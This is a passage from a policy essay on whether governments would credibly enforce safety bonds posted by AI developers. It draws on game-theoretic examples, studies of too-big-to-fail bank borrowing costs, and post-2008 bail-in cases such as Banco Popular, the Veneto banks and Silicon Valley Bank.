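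The largest bond the government would credibly collect is $5 billion. Deterring a developer that would gain $1 billion from a breach takes a $2 billion bond, which the government would collect. Deterring a developer that would gain $3 billion takes a $6 billion bond, but the government would waive that, so the developer expects to lose nothing and breaks its commitment. A smaller bond would not deter it either. Even for the $1 billion breach, a $6 billion bond is a weaker deterrent than a $2 billion bond.

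If *k* is the increase in the chance of failure for each $1 billion taken, here 0.01, the largest credible bond in billions of dollars is

*R / (k × D)*

The largest credible bond shrinks as the firm becomes more important. If the firm's collapse would do $120 billion of damage instead of $60 billion, the limit is $2.5 billion. A government's threats are therefore least credible against the developers whose failure would do the most damage, at least when losing the bond would put them in danger.

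The earlier formula for the expected loss treated the chance of waiver as a fixed number. In this game it jumps from zero to one as the bond passes $5 billion. Real officials would not switch so abruptly, and they could also settle for part of the bond. If the public gave the government full credit for collecting $5 billion of a $6 billion bond, the last $1 billion would add no deterrence.

### What the limit depends on

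A bigger bond can be less credible mainly because the developer's chance of failure rises with the size of the bond. But that chance barely rises for a company with plenty of cash. Taking money that the developer deposited with a custodian years earlier should also be safer than taking money it has to find in a week, since the company has already learned to operate without the deposit.

The game also assumes that *R*, the value of the government's word, stays at $3 billion whatever the size of the bond. But waiving a $10 billion forfeiture would probably embarrass a government more than waiving a $2 billion one. The expected damage grows by $0.6 billion for each $1 billion of bond, so if *R* grew faster than that, the limit would disappear.

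The limit also depends on how officials value the money they collect. The game does not include this value, on the reasoning that the public gains what the developer's owners lose. But a government might count each dollar collected as a net gain of 30 cents, because it replaces a tax that would have discouraged work. The limit would then rise from $5 billion to $10 billion. A government that gave no weight to the owners' losses would count the full dollar, and since each dollar taken causes only 60 cents of expected damage, it would collect a bond of any size. There would be a limit again only if the firm's collapse would do more than $100 billion of damage.

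Finally, the game assumes that a failing company stops working. If the government could keep the company's services running under new owners, *D* would be much smaller. If *D* were $12 billion, the largest credible bond would be $25 billion.

### When several developers break the same commitment

In the flood-plain example, people expect levees because many of them build houses there, while a single house might not be worth a levee. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer developed this idea for banks in a 2007 paper on what they called "too many to fail." Healthy banks can buy a bank that fails alone, but when many fail together, few buyers have the money, and a regulator that wouldn't have rescued one bank rescues some or all of them. Banks that expect this have a reason to make similar loans, so that if they fail, they fail together. The effect is stronger for small banks, because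 a large one may expect a rescue even if it fails alone.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole reached a related conclusion in 2012 about banks that fund long-term investments with short-term debt. When enough banks are in trouble, the authorities cut interest rates, which helps every bank that borrowed short-term. Each bank therefore gains more from taking the risk of borrowing short-term if the others do it too, which Farhi and Tirole call collective moral hazard.

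The same could happen with safety bonds. Suppose that five developers each post $4 billion and each would gain $1 billion by skipping the same test. If only one skips it, the government takes the bond, because the expected damage of $2.4 billion is less than the $3 billion value of keeping its word. The developer therefore expects to lose $2 billion by skipping the test, so it runs the test. If all five skip it and every breach is established, taking all the bonds would cause $12 billion of expected damage.

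Whether the government would then spare all five developers depends on the cost of breaking its word five times. If the cost is still $3 billion, because the public sees a single decision, the government waives every bond. If it is $3 billion for each developer, or $15 billion in total, the government takes every bond. But each collapse may also do more damage, because the rivals that would have taken over a failed company's customers are in trouble themselves. If each collapse would now do $100 billion of damage, the expected total damage is $20 billion, which exceeds the $15 billion cost of breaking its word, so the government waives every bond.

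If the developers expect that, there are two stable outcomes. Either they all run the test because each expects the others to, or they all skip it because each expects the others to skip it and expects to lose nothing. They could reach the second outcome without conspiring, since one early release that goes unpunished might persuade the others to hurry.

There are reasons to doubt that this would happen often. If five companies could all easily afford to lose $4 billion, breaching together wouldn't protect them, because forfeiture wouldn't endanger any of them. A developer that kept its commitment while its rivals lost their bonds could win their customers, so it would have a reason to comply and perhaps to report the others. The government could also take only some of the bonds. If each developer with a proven breach had a 60% chance of losing its $4 billion, it would expect to lose $1.2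 billion by joining in, more than the $1 billion it would gain. However, choosing which companies to punish would be hard to defend in court.

A breach by every developer can also mean that the commitment was bad. If all five miss a deadline because nobody has yet built a reliable version of the test, leniency is reasonable. But the government would have to distinguish that case from one in which all five decided to save money, and the developers would give the same explanation in both.

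### Reputation

Governments usually face more than one case, and enforcing this bond helps persuade developers to take future bonds seriously. The game includes this benefit as *R*. If credible bonds prevent $300 million of expected harm a year, and a single waiver would permanently destroy that credibility, then at a discount rate of 10% the credibility is worth $3 billion.

The number falls if the people deciding don't expect to still be in office when the benefit arrives. At a discount rate of 20% it is $1.5 billion, and the largest credible bond drops from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. It also falls if the government can excuse a waiver as a one-time exception, since later developers may then believe that the next bond will be enforced. But a developer as important as the one that was spared would have little reason to believe this.

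Reputation can still be stronger than this calculation implies. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, analyzed a company that faces a series of challengers and would rather give in to each one than fight. If the challengers think there is even a small chance that the company enjoys fighting, it gains by fighting the early ones to deter the rest. This incentive weakens as fewer challengers remain. A new agency could use the same strategy and enforce the first few bonds, so that developers suspect it will always do so.

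The agency needs enough visible cases to build a reputation for enforcing bonds. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and years might pass between proven breaches. If the early breaches come from small developers, taking their bonds is easy and gives little evidence of how the agency would treat a large one. The agency could also waive bonds quietly, which wouldn't damage its reputation if nobody heard about it.

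### Keeping developers guessing

Central banks have often refused to say whether they would rescue a particular bank. They call this constructive ambiguity, and it is meant to make banks more careful because they can't count on help. A government could be equally vague about whether it would enforce a safety bond.

The government can deter a breach by being vague about how much damage it thinks the developer's collapse would do. Suppose the developer considers $60 billion and $20 billion equally likely, and has posted a $12 billion bond. If the estimate is $20 billion, the largest credible bond is $15 billion, so the developer expects the government to take its bond. If the estimate is $60 billion, it expects the government to waive the bond. With a 50% chance that someone establishes the breach, its expected loss is a quarter of $12 billion, or $3 billion. That is enough to deter the $3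 billion breach, which no bond could deter when the developer knew the estimate was $60 billion.

But the government would do better still if the developer were sure that the damage was only $20 billion. Ambiguity helps only with firms that would otherwise expect a waiver. It helps least with the most important firms, because everyone, including their lenders, can see that they are important even if officials stay silent. The first waiver also removes much of the doubt, and a company with good contacts in government may have known all along whether the bond would be enforced. Officials who refuse to commit themselves in public also find it easier to be lenient in private.

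### Giving the decision to someone else

The government could hand the decision to an independent body that cares more about enforcing the rules than about the developer's survival. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff similarly proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the game, an agency that gave the collapse half its true weight would count $30 billion of damage instead of $60 billion and would take any bond up to $10 billion.

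If an agency enforces the bond, the government must still resist overruling it. If the government values keeping its word at $3 billion and avoiding the political trouble of overruling the agency at another $2 billion, it will let a forfeiture stand as long as the expected damage is no more than $5 billion. The largest credible bond is then about $8.3 billion. Delegation helps more when overruling the agency is politically harder. However, it protects only the forfeiture itself, and another department could still return the money through contracts or tax credits.

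Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change. Congress could set monetary and budget rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that it would be obvious when an official broke them. But they wanted the process to be slow "in all but emergency situations," and officials would call the imminent collapse of an important AI developer an emergency. A rule with that exception would bind the government only in the easy cases.

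Another method, based on Dewatripont and Maskin's model, is to make leniency depend on more than one party. If the first bank has only $1 billion, it must find a second bank to finish a poor project. The second bank can't see how well the first has supervised the managers, and it wants a share of the proceeds, so the first has less reason to supervise. The expected return may then fall from $1.4 billion to, say, $0.9 billion. Finishing is no longer worth another $1 billion, so the threat to stop is believable and managers of poor projects don't seek funding. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler reason, that a new deal is harder to reach when more people must agree to it.

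A bond would be harder to waive for the same reason if an agency, a court and a victims' fund all had to agree. However, small banks in the model also turn away projects that are slow but very profitable. Such a bond would likewise be hard to waive even when the breach was an honest mistake or the test proved impossible.

### Assuming that the government will give in

In a 2016 paper on bailouts, V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe modeled a benevolent government that can't commit itself to letting firms go bankrupt. In their model, private contracts work well but sometimes end in costly bankruptcies, and the government steps in to avoid those costs. Firms expect these bailouts, and that expectation creates inefficiencies. Allowing the government to rewrite a failing firm's contracts helps but isn't enough. Chari and Kehoe concluded that the government should also limit firms' debt and tax their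 size, so that it is less tempted to intervene later.

A regulator who followed this advice would start with the largest bond the government would actually collect, instead of asking how large the bond should be. In the game this is $5 billion, which can't deter a breach worth $3 billion to the developer if the chance of proving the breach is only 50%. If audits raised that chance to 60%, the $5 billion bond would be just large enough. Limits on the developer's debt would make it less likely to fail after a forfeiture, so the government would be willing to collect a larger bond.

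Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that governments can save money on policing by raising fines, because a large fine imposed rarely can deter as well as a small fine imposed often. This works only if the government would actually impose the large fine. It may not enforce a bond when forfeiture could sink an important company, so the regulator instead needs smaller bonds and more inspectors.

A government that can't bring itself to take a bond may not enforce limits on debt and size either. Chari and Kehoe's limits have the advantage of applying before anything has gone wrong, when enforcing them is unlikely to cause a collapse. But the government would have to keep enforcing a debt limit through years when the developer, its investors and perhaps the military all wanted the company to grow, with no disaster to remind anyone why the limit was there.

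## What bank borrowing costs show about expected rescue

The case against safety bonds depends on developers, lenders and insurers expecting leniency and acting on it. Economists can't observe such expectations directly, but for decades they have inferred them from the interest rates banks pay, since lenders who expect a rescue charge less. They mostly agree that lenders in 2008 expected large banks to be safe from collapse, but disagree about how much of that expectation remains.

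### From Continental Illinois to Lehman Brothers

In May 1984 foreign depositors and other banks withdrew their money from Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was then among the largest in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which by law insured deposits only up to $100,000, promised to protect all of the bank's depositors and general creditors. The agency came to own most of the bank, and the old shareholders lost nearly everything. Congressman Stewart McKinney popularized the phrase "too big to fail" to describe the rescue, according to the Australian National University.

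In September 1984 a senior bank regulator told Congress that the government would not let the largest banks fail, and *The Wall Street Journal* printed a list of eleven. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in 1990 that the share prices of the listed banks rose on the news while those of other banks fell. Investors reacted to the newspaper's version of the policy, which differed from what the regulator intended. An expected rescue can therefore be worth money to a firm even if no official has promised it.

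The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac benefited from such an expectation for much longer. Their securities stated that the US government did not guarantee them, but investors lent to the companies at rates close to the Treasury's. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2005 that this unwritten backing accounted for much of the companies' market value. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and the Treasury promised up to $100 billion to each. The lenders were repaid, as they had expected, but shareholders lost almost all their money.

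About a week later the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. The next day the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for almost 80% of the company. Lenders could draw opposite lessons from that week. The government had shown that it might refuse to help, but the panic after Lehman's failure showed how much damage refusing could do. Duffie (2020), in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, thinks creditors became less confident of a rescue. Before 2008, he writes, they lent to giant banks for one year at only about 0.1 percentage points above a nearly risk-free rate, and the gap never returned to that level.

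### What a lender's price contains

The extra interest that a risky borrower pays is called its credit spread. Economists measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. IMF (2014), a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's report on global financial stability, breaks the spread into its parts:

*credit spread = q × [p × S + (1 − p) × L]*

Here *q* is the yearly chance that the bank gets into distress, and *p* is the chance that the government then rescues it. Lenders lose a share *L* of their money without a rescue and a smaller share *S* with one.

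Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of distress each year, and its lenders would then lose 40% of their money without a rescue and nothing with one. They charge 40 basis points for this risk if they expect no rescue, and 10 if they think a rescue is 75% likely. The 30-point difference is the subsidy, worth $300 million a year on $100 billion of debt. An outsider can observe only the 10 points lenders charge, so each method below estimates what they would charge if they expected no rescue.

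The subsidy also depends on how healthy the bank is. If the chance of distress falls from 1% to 0.1%, the subsidy falls from 30 basis points to 3, even if lenders are just as sure that a distressed bank would be rescued. A small subsidy in a calm year therefore doesn't show that lenders have stopped expecting help.

### Estimates from credit ratings

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. For banks, they have usually published one grade for the bank's own strength and another that includes the help they expect it to receive. Ueda and Weder di Mauro (2012), in *Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, used the difference between the two grades to estimate how much expected government support raised each bank's overall grade. They then used the long-run relationship between grades and interest rates to convert that increase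 into a reduction in the bank's interest rate. For a large worldwide sample of banks, the estimated subsidy was 60 basis points at the end of 2007 and 80 at the end of 2009.

This method depends on the rating agencies' judgment, which changes slowly and differs between agencies. In November 2013, Moody's sharply reduced the support it assumed for large banks, so a researcher using its ratings would find a much smaller subsidy for American banks than one using Fitch's.

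Credit ratings can separate a bank's chance of distress from its chance of rescue, which most other methods can't do. In 2013 the IMF estimated the average subsidy to large American banks at about 15 basis points, and the subsidy to one in distress, with a rating just below investment grade, at about 75. The subsidy to distressed banks was higher than before the crisis, mainly because rating agencies had come to expect more support for investment banks. An AI developer that has just caused a disaster and owes its bond would be more like the distressed bank than the average one.

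### Large banks against small ones

Comparing the interest rates of large and small banks is easier but can mislead. Large American banks paid higher rates than smaller ones for most of the decade to 2013, and some people in the industry concluded that large banks received no subsidy. But large banks also borrowed more relative to their capital. When the IMF compared them with smaller banks that had borrowed about as heavily, the large banks paid less.

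Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2014), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, controlled for such differences and also tested whether lenders charged more when a bank became riskier. In American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012, lenders charged most financial institutions more as their risk rose, but not the largest ones. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the largest institutions' borrowing costs were lower by about 28 basis points a year on average over 1990 to 2010, with a peak above 120 in 2009.

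Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, made the most thorough comparison. Its *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) estimated 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013. Each model compared bond costs for a company with $1 trillion in assets and one with $10 billion and the same credit risk. The models differed in how they measured size, risk and how easily investors could sell the bonds.

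In all 42 models, the larger company paid less to borrow in 2008 and 2009. In 30 of them, it paid more by 2013, so the advantage had apparently shrunk or reversed. But the estimates varied widely, from 17 to 630 basis points in the larger company's favor in 2008. For 2013, it paid 23 to 59 basis points more in models that measured size by total assets, but 161 to 196 basis points less in models that only separated companies above and below $50 billion.

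GAO then asked what would have happened if banks had remained as risky as they were in 2008. Under that assumption, most models showed an advantage for the larger company in most years, including 2013. Americans for Financial Reform (AFR 2014), a group that campaigns for stricter bank rules, stressed this result and read the report as clear evidence of an advantage from 2006 to 2011 that would generally return in riskier times. This fits the formula, because healthier banks reduce the subsidy even if lenders expect the same help. But GAO also found that the advantage was weaker in 2013 than in 2008 at the same level of risk, which suggests that lenders' expectations of help had fallen too.

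### Share prices and options

A rescue often repays lenders but wipes out shareholders. If investors expect that, a bank's share price reflects its chance of failing, while the price of its debt also reflects the chance of rescue. The IMF therefore used share prices to calculate what a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, would cost if the government never helped, and then subtracted the swap's actual price. The estimates below are for each region's most important banks.

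| Region | Subsidy from swaps and share prices, 2013 (basis points) | Subsidy from ratings, 2013 (basis points) | Yearly value to the region's global banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 60 | 25 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 20 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 90 | 60 | $90–300 billion |

The dollar ranges are wide partly because the methods differ, and the IMF advises caution in using them. The swap method also assumes that shareholders lose everything in a rescue. In 2008 and 2009 they sometimes kept part of their investment, as when the US government put capital into banks without canceling the old shares. If investors expect this, share prices already include some of the subsidy, and the method understates it.

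The same data show how quickly expectations can change. The estimated subsidy to the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley rose after the government helped save their competitor Bear Stearns in March 2008. It fell to zero in the month after Lehman's collapse, then rose again after 2009, by which time both firms had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

Options on bank shares measure whether investors expect the government to save the whole industry. A put option pays its owner when a share price falls below a set level, so it works like insurance against a crash. An investor can buy a put on each large bank or a single put on an index of financial shares. The separate puts cost more because they pay out even when only one bank collapses. Between 2007 and 2009, the difference in cost grew to about four times its earlier level, although it should shrink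 in a general crisis, when bank shares fall together.

Insurance against the collapse of the whole industry was therefore surprisingly cheap, probably because investors expected the government to let a single bank's shares fall but to step in before the whole industry collapsed. This matches the idea of "too many to fail". Buyers may also have doubted that sellers of the index put could pay in such a crisis. Unlike the lending studies, this evidence concerns shareholders, whose protection matters most for a safety bond. But it is weak evidence about whether a government would spare a single developer.

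### Whether Lehman changed lenders' minds

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that the largest American banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow after the 2008 financial crisis than before it, at the same risk of insolvency. They concluded that creditors had come to expect much larger losses if one of these banks neared insolvency.

An earlier version of the work, which Berndt and colleagues presented in 2019, shows how to make such an inference. They measured how far each company's assets stood above the level at which its owners would default, relative to how much those assets usually fluctuated. Because they assumed that lenders expected rescues only for big banks, they used companies outside banking to measure how lenders had repriced risk in general. If big banks' spreads rose after Lehman by more than these two factors could explain, they attributed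 the rest to a lower expected chance of rescue.

This method is better at estimating how much the chance of rescue changed than what the chance was. The data could not separate the chances before and after the crisis, so the economists had to assume one to estimate the other. Assuming a 20% chance after the crisis gave an estimate of 63% before it, while assuming zero afterwards gave 49%. The published version uses a more detailed model of six large banks with data from 2001 to 2022, and its estimates of the chance of rescue are quite different. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) reports that the chance of no rescue was about 5% before the crisis and between 10% and 20% afterwards. A rescue was still about 87% likely on average.

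In each version, the chance of creditors being left with the loss at least roughly doubled. The versions differ on whether a rescue is now likely, which matters more for a safety bond. Suppose a lender has lent a developer $4 billion and would lose all of it in a collapse without a rescue. Her expected loss in a collapse is $200 million if the chance of rescue is 95%, $520 million if it is 87%, and $3.2 billion if it is 20%. Only the last figure would give her a strong reason to demand the developer's test results.

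In *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, Falasconi (2025), an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion about the direction of change by a different method. He estimated banks' chance of default from put options on their shares, and used swap prices to work out how much lenders expected to lose in a default. He puts that loss at about 10% before the crisis, 40% during it and close to 30% through much of the 2010s. Large American banks' spreads were 34 basis points higher after 2010 than before 2008. He attributes a rise of 28 points to a lower chance of rescue and 18 to weaker banks, partly offset by a fall of about 12 from stricter capital rules. The paper is a draft, and elsewhere it gives the share due to lower rescue expectations as about 40%, so its estimate of the direction is more trustworthy than its exact split.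 In the 2026 version, Falasconi adds that ignoring rescue expectations would make the stricter rules look twice as important as they were.

### The case that little changed

Several studies found that the reforms left the expectation of rescue roughly where it had been before the crisis. In *Bank rescues and bailout expectations*, Hett and Schmidt (2017) compared movements in credit spreads and share prices. They found that expectations peaked after the rescues that followed Lehman's failure, then returned to their old level once the Dodd-Frank Act was under way. That 2010 law gave US regulators the power to impose losses on a failing bank's creditors, but on this account it only reversed the increase that the crisis had caused. Hett and Schmidt also found that lenders were less sensitive to risk at government-sponsored enterprises, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, than at investment banks.

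The IMF's ratings estimates support this view for the United States, since rating agencies expected at least as much help for a distressed bank in 2013 as before the crisis. The 2014 version of Acharya and colleagues' paper also found that the reforms had not ended expectations of support. Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers raised a different objection in 2016, arguing that large banks had become less profitable and so riskier than their accounts suggested. This could explain higher borrowing costs even if the expected chance of rescue had not changed.

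The newer evidence weakens these objections. When Acharya and colleagues extended their data to 2020, they found that the difference between large and small firms disappeared after 2012, and they now read their results as consistent with stronger discipline from lenders. Falasconi's estimate allows for weaker banks and still assigns most of the increase to a lower chance of rescue. The IMF's data ended in 2013, when many of the new rules were unfinished. Expectations of rescue have probably fallen since 2008, but even the published estimate of the decline leaves a rescue far more likely than not. Its data stop before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 and the Swiss government arranged its sale, and Berndt says the findings apply only to the period that ended in 2022.

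### Cheaper money and riskier banks

All these estimates concern prices. A bank that borrows cheaply because lenders expect a rescue receives a subsidy but might still run its business carefully. Cheap funding could even make its owners more cautious, because they would lose it if the bank failed.

Evidence that guarantees change behavior is harder to get, because large banks differ from small ones in many ways besides their chance of rescue. One of the best tests comes from Germany, which agreed in 2001 to end the state guarantees behind its public savings banks. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler found that these banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers and charged the others more. German banks that had never had the guarantee made no such change. However, the guarantee was written into law, and banks might respond less to the mere hope of a rescue.

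*Bailouts and Moral Hazard* studies unwritten guarantees in many countries, using Fitch's ratings of how likely each bank is to receive support. Lehman's failure briefly reduced moral hazard, but the effect faded as people saw how much damage the failure had done. If the same happened with safety bonds, one forfeiture that badly hurt the economy could leave developers more confident of leniency than before.

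Other evidence is mixed. The IMF cites a study of American loans that found bigger banks took more risk and a British study that found they did not. In an earlier paper on banks in rich countries, Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found no sign that guarantees made protected banks riskier, except at banks the state owned outright. The protected banks' competitors did take more risk, perhaps because the protected banks' cheap funding cut into their profits. If the same happened among AI developers, a rescue expected for one company could push its rivals to skip tests.

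Banks also changed their behavior when the expectation of rescue weakened. Duffie reports that the largest American banks became much less eager to expand after the crisis, which he attributes to the loss of cheap funding. He estimates that this subsidy made up about 31% of their market value before the crisis. Falasconi finds that lower expectations of rescue and stricter rules contributed about equally to the extra return that banks demanded for holding risky assets after 2010.

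The bank evidence therefore gives stronger support to the claim that expected rescue lowers borrowing costs than to the claim that it makes firms careless. It gives even less support to claims about the kind of care that a safety bond is meant to secure. A bank takes more risk mainly by borrowing more or making worse loans, and its lenders can see some of that in its accounts, but an AI developer that skips a safety test may leave no trace of it there.

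### Applying the methods to AI developers

None of these studies covers an AI developer, and applying their methods to one would require the kind of data that banks have produced for many years. For the ratings method, an agency would have to publish two grades for a developer, one for its own strength and one that includes expected government support. Agencies routinely do this for banks but usually give an ordinary company a single grade. The grades would also have to distinguish government support from parent-company support, as Fitch does for banks. Otherwise, a developer that could rely on a rich parent or investor might appear to have a government guarantee.

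Measuring expected rescue by comparing bonds requires many bonds from similar companies that nobody expects the government to save. GAO could compare trillion-dollar banks with much smaller ones, but there are too few frontier developers to do the same. Researchers could instead compare developers with other technology companies that are equally close to default, as Berndt and colleagues compared banks with companies in other industries. That would not help with a developer like Google, because its parent, Alphabet, borrows for the whole group, including a very profitable advertising business. The rate on Alphabet's bonds is therefore almost no guide to what would happen if the AI division failed.

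Swap and option methods need frequent trading in both the company's debt and its shares. For a publicly traded developer such as Anthropic, researchers can estimate the chance of default from its share options once enough of them trade. To estimate the chance of rescue separately, they would also need a reliable market price for insuring its debt. Even then, they would have only a short record, whereas the bank studies drew on many years of prices and a crisis in which the government visibly saved some firms and let another fail.

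Even with good data, debt prices would not reveal the most likely kind of leniency, because they reflect what lenders expect to lose if a company can't pay its debts. If the government quietly waived a $4 billion bond for a developer with $100 billion in cash, the developer's interest rate would barely move, because its lenders would be almost as safe if it had to pay.

Share prices could help show whether investors expect a waiver, because owners gain from one even when the company is healthy. The IMF studied how prices moved on the days when governments announced bank reforms. If a court ordered a developer to forfeit $4 billion, researchers could do the same for the day of the ruling. If the developer's market value fell by only $1 billion, investors might be expecting the government to return most of the money. But they might instead have expected the ruling and sold their shares weeks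 earlier, so researchers would have to track the price from the first news of the breach, and other news about the company would also affect the price over that longer period.

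## Whether losses agreed in advance were imposed on banks after 2008

After 2008 governments wrote rules for handling bank failures, and several banks have since failed under them. Many of these rules rely on bail-in, which imposes a failing firm's losses on its shareholders and creditors under terms fixed in advance, so that public money isn't needed. A bond whose holders agree to lose their money if the bank fails is the closest thing to a safety bond that governments have tested at scale.

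Regulators imposed large losses on shareholders and holders of the riskiest bonds, but they usually spared depositors and ordinary lenders. Courts in Switzerland and India later ruled that officials lacked the power to cancel bonds, although the Swiss case is under appeal.

### The rules written after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest American banks to write living wills, which explain how each could go through ordinary bankruptcy without badly damaging the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review them. If the two agencies decide that a plan is not credible and the bank doesn't fix it, they can restrict the bank's growth and eventually order it to sell businesses.

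In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the resolution plans of five of the eight most systemically important US banks, which were meant to show how each bank could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. Four banks fixed their plans, but Wells Fargo did not, so in December the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banks or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the ban four months later. The agencies penalized a huge, healthy bank for failing to plan adequately, much as a safety bond would, but the penalty was mild.

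Title II of the act covers failures that bankruptcy can't handle safely. The Federal Reserve's board and usually the FDIC's must each recommend a takeover by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. The FDIC then takes control and removes the managers responsible for the failure. It pays shareholders nothing until it has paid everyone else, and it can reclaim up to two years' pay from the executives most to blame. The Treasury may lend money to keep services running, but the FDIC must repay it from the failed firm's assets or a levy on other large financial companies. No company is known to have gone through this process.

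If a big bank fails, the FDIC plans to take over only the parent company and keep the subsidiaries open. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in assets, funded by $80 billion from shareholders, $100 billion of long-term debt issued by the parent, and $820 billion of deposits and other borrowing. If it loses $110 billion, the shareholders lose their $80 billion and the parent's lenders lose $30 billion. The FDIC turns the lenders' remaining $70 billion into new shares, so the bank continues with $70 billion of capital and the depositors lose nothing.

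This works only if the parent has issued enough debt of the right kind. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, set a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC). The world's most important banks must have issued shares and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. Depositors are repaid before the holders of this debt. By late 2021 all these banks said they met the standard, except four in emerging economies that had until 2025, according to an FSB release that Mondo Visione reposted.

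Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds are meant to absorb losses earlier. They have no repayment date, the bank may skip interest payments, and holders lose their money or receive shares if the bank's capital falls below a set level. The same can happen if the regulator decides that the bank can't survive without help. Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-down and conversion triggers* explains that Credit Suisse wrote this second trigger into its bond contracts, whereas British and EU law directly gives the authorities the power to write down or convert the bonds. Investors accept these terms in return for high interest. One Credit Suisse bond issued in 2022 paid 9.75% a year, according to a list from FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator.

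### Banco Popular and the Veneto banks in June 2017

On June 6, 2017, the European Central Bank declared that Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, was failing or likely to fail after customers had withdrawn billions of euros. Overnight the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, canceled the bank's shares and AT1 bonds. It turned the next class of junior bonds into new shares and sold those shares to Santander, a rival bank, for one euro. This cost depositors and governments nothing.

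The authorities sold Banco Popular without a clear account of its finances. A hurried valuation put its net worth between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion. The sale and the forfeiture of investors' securities still stood, and in June 2022 the EU's General Court dismissed the leading challenges. However, Santander, the private buyer, returned part of the loss to the customers it most wanted to keep. It offered up to €980 million of its own bonds to those who had lost money on Popular's securities, if they agreed not to sue.

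Less than three weeks later, Italy avoided a full bail-in for two Veneto banks, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca. The Single Resolution Board decided that neither was important enough for the European procedure, so they went into liquidation under Italian law. Italy then argued that their collapse would seriously harm the regional economy, and provided about €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees so that the bank Intesa Sanpaolo would take over the healthy business. The European Commission approved the aid.

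Shareholders and junior bondholders bore losses. Senior bondholders lost nothing, although the European procedure could have imposed losses on them. Italy also arranged compensation for many small investors who had bought the junior bonds. The two banks were judged not important enough for the European procedure but important enough to receive public money. A government that controls one of these judgments can get around a rule without breaking it.

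Who would bear the losses also mattered. Italian banks had sold junior bonds to ordinary savers, and bail-in had become politically toxic after such savers lost money when four small banks failed in 2015. A safety bond would be harder to collect if the loss fell on the developer's employees or small shareholders than if it fell on a few wealthy investors.

### The Financial Stability Board's verdict

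FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to close, with net benefits to society. Its measures of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss, had improved, which suggested that investors believed the new rules. But it also found that countries had not fully carried out the reforms, and that authorities needed better information on how a bail-in would affect the rest of the financial system. It concluded that banks had survived the pandemic because of public support as well as their own strength.

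Few large banks failed between the reforms and the FSB report. The report's preface acknowledges that the evaluation had to rely on indirect evidence, such as what investors seemed to expect if a bank failed. Inferences from that evidence are open to the same doubts as the estimates from borrowing costs.

In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a comment on the FSB's 2020 draft evaluation, the economist Martin Hellwig (2021) called the system "safer, yes, but not safe". He argued that governments still couldn't close a very important bank without severe damage, because politicians did not accept bail-in and the EU had too little money to keep such a bank running while officials reorganized it. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, welcomed most of the evaluation but complained that one finding was too broad to describe its members.

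The FSB and Hellwig disagreed partly about which question to ask. The FSB asked whether the rules had improved since 2008, and they plainly had. Hellwig asked whether a government would follow them when a large bank was in a panic, which matters more for a safety bond. Two years later, officials in the United States and Switzerland had to decide whether to do so.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

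On March 9, 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies. California's regulator closed it the next morning. The FDIC insures deposits only up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account, and about nine-tenths of this bank's deposits were uninsured. The day the bank closed, the agency announced that uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week and a claim on the proceeds from selling the bank's assets.

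Federal authorities reversed the announcement two days later. On Sunday, as New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, they promised that every depositor of both banks could withdraw all their money on Monday. They feared that companies would otherwise pull uninsured deposits out of other regional banks.

Officials did not use Title II. A 1991 law requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which normally rules out protecting uninsured depositors. The law has an exception for systemic risk, which needs the same kind of approval as Title II, with two-thirds votes of both boards and then a decision by the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks that the FDIC had already taken over. Both banks met that condition, so officials could protect depositors, but the narrower rule prevented them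 from rescuing the owners.

Shareholders lost their claims on the banks, and the authorities removed senior managers and refused to protect certain unsecured lenders. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company filed for bankruptcy within a week. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that covering uninsured depositors had cost its insurance fund $16.3 billion, and it later raised the figure. The law requires other banks to repay such costs, so the agency charged roughly 110 banks that held large amounts of uninsured deposits, and taxpayers did not pay directly. The Federal Reserve also lent to other banks against their bonds at face value, even though many of those bonds had fallen in price, which subsidized any bank that borrowed.

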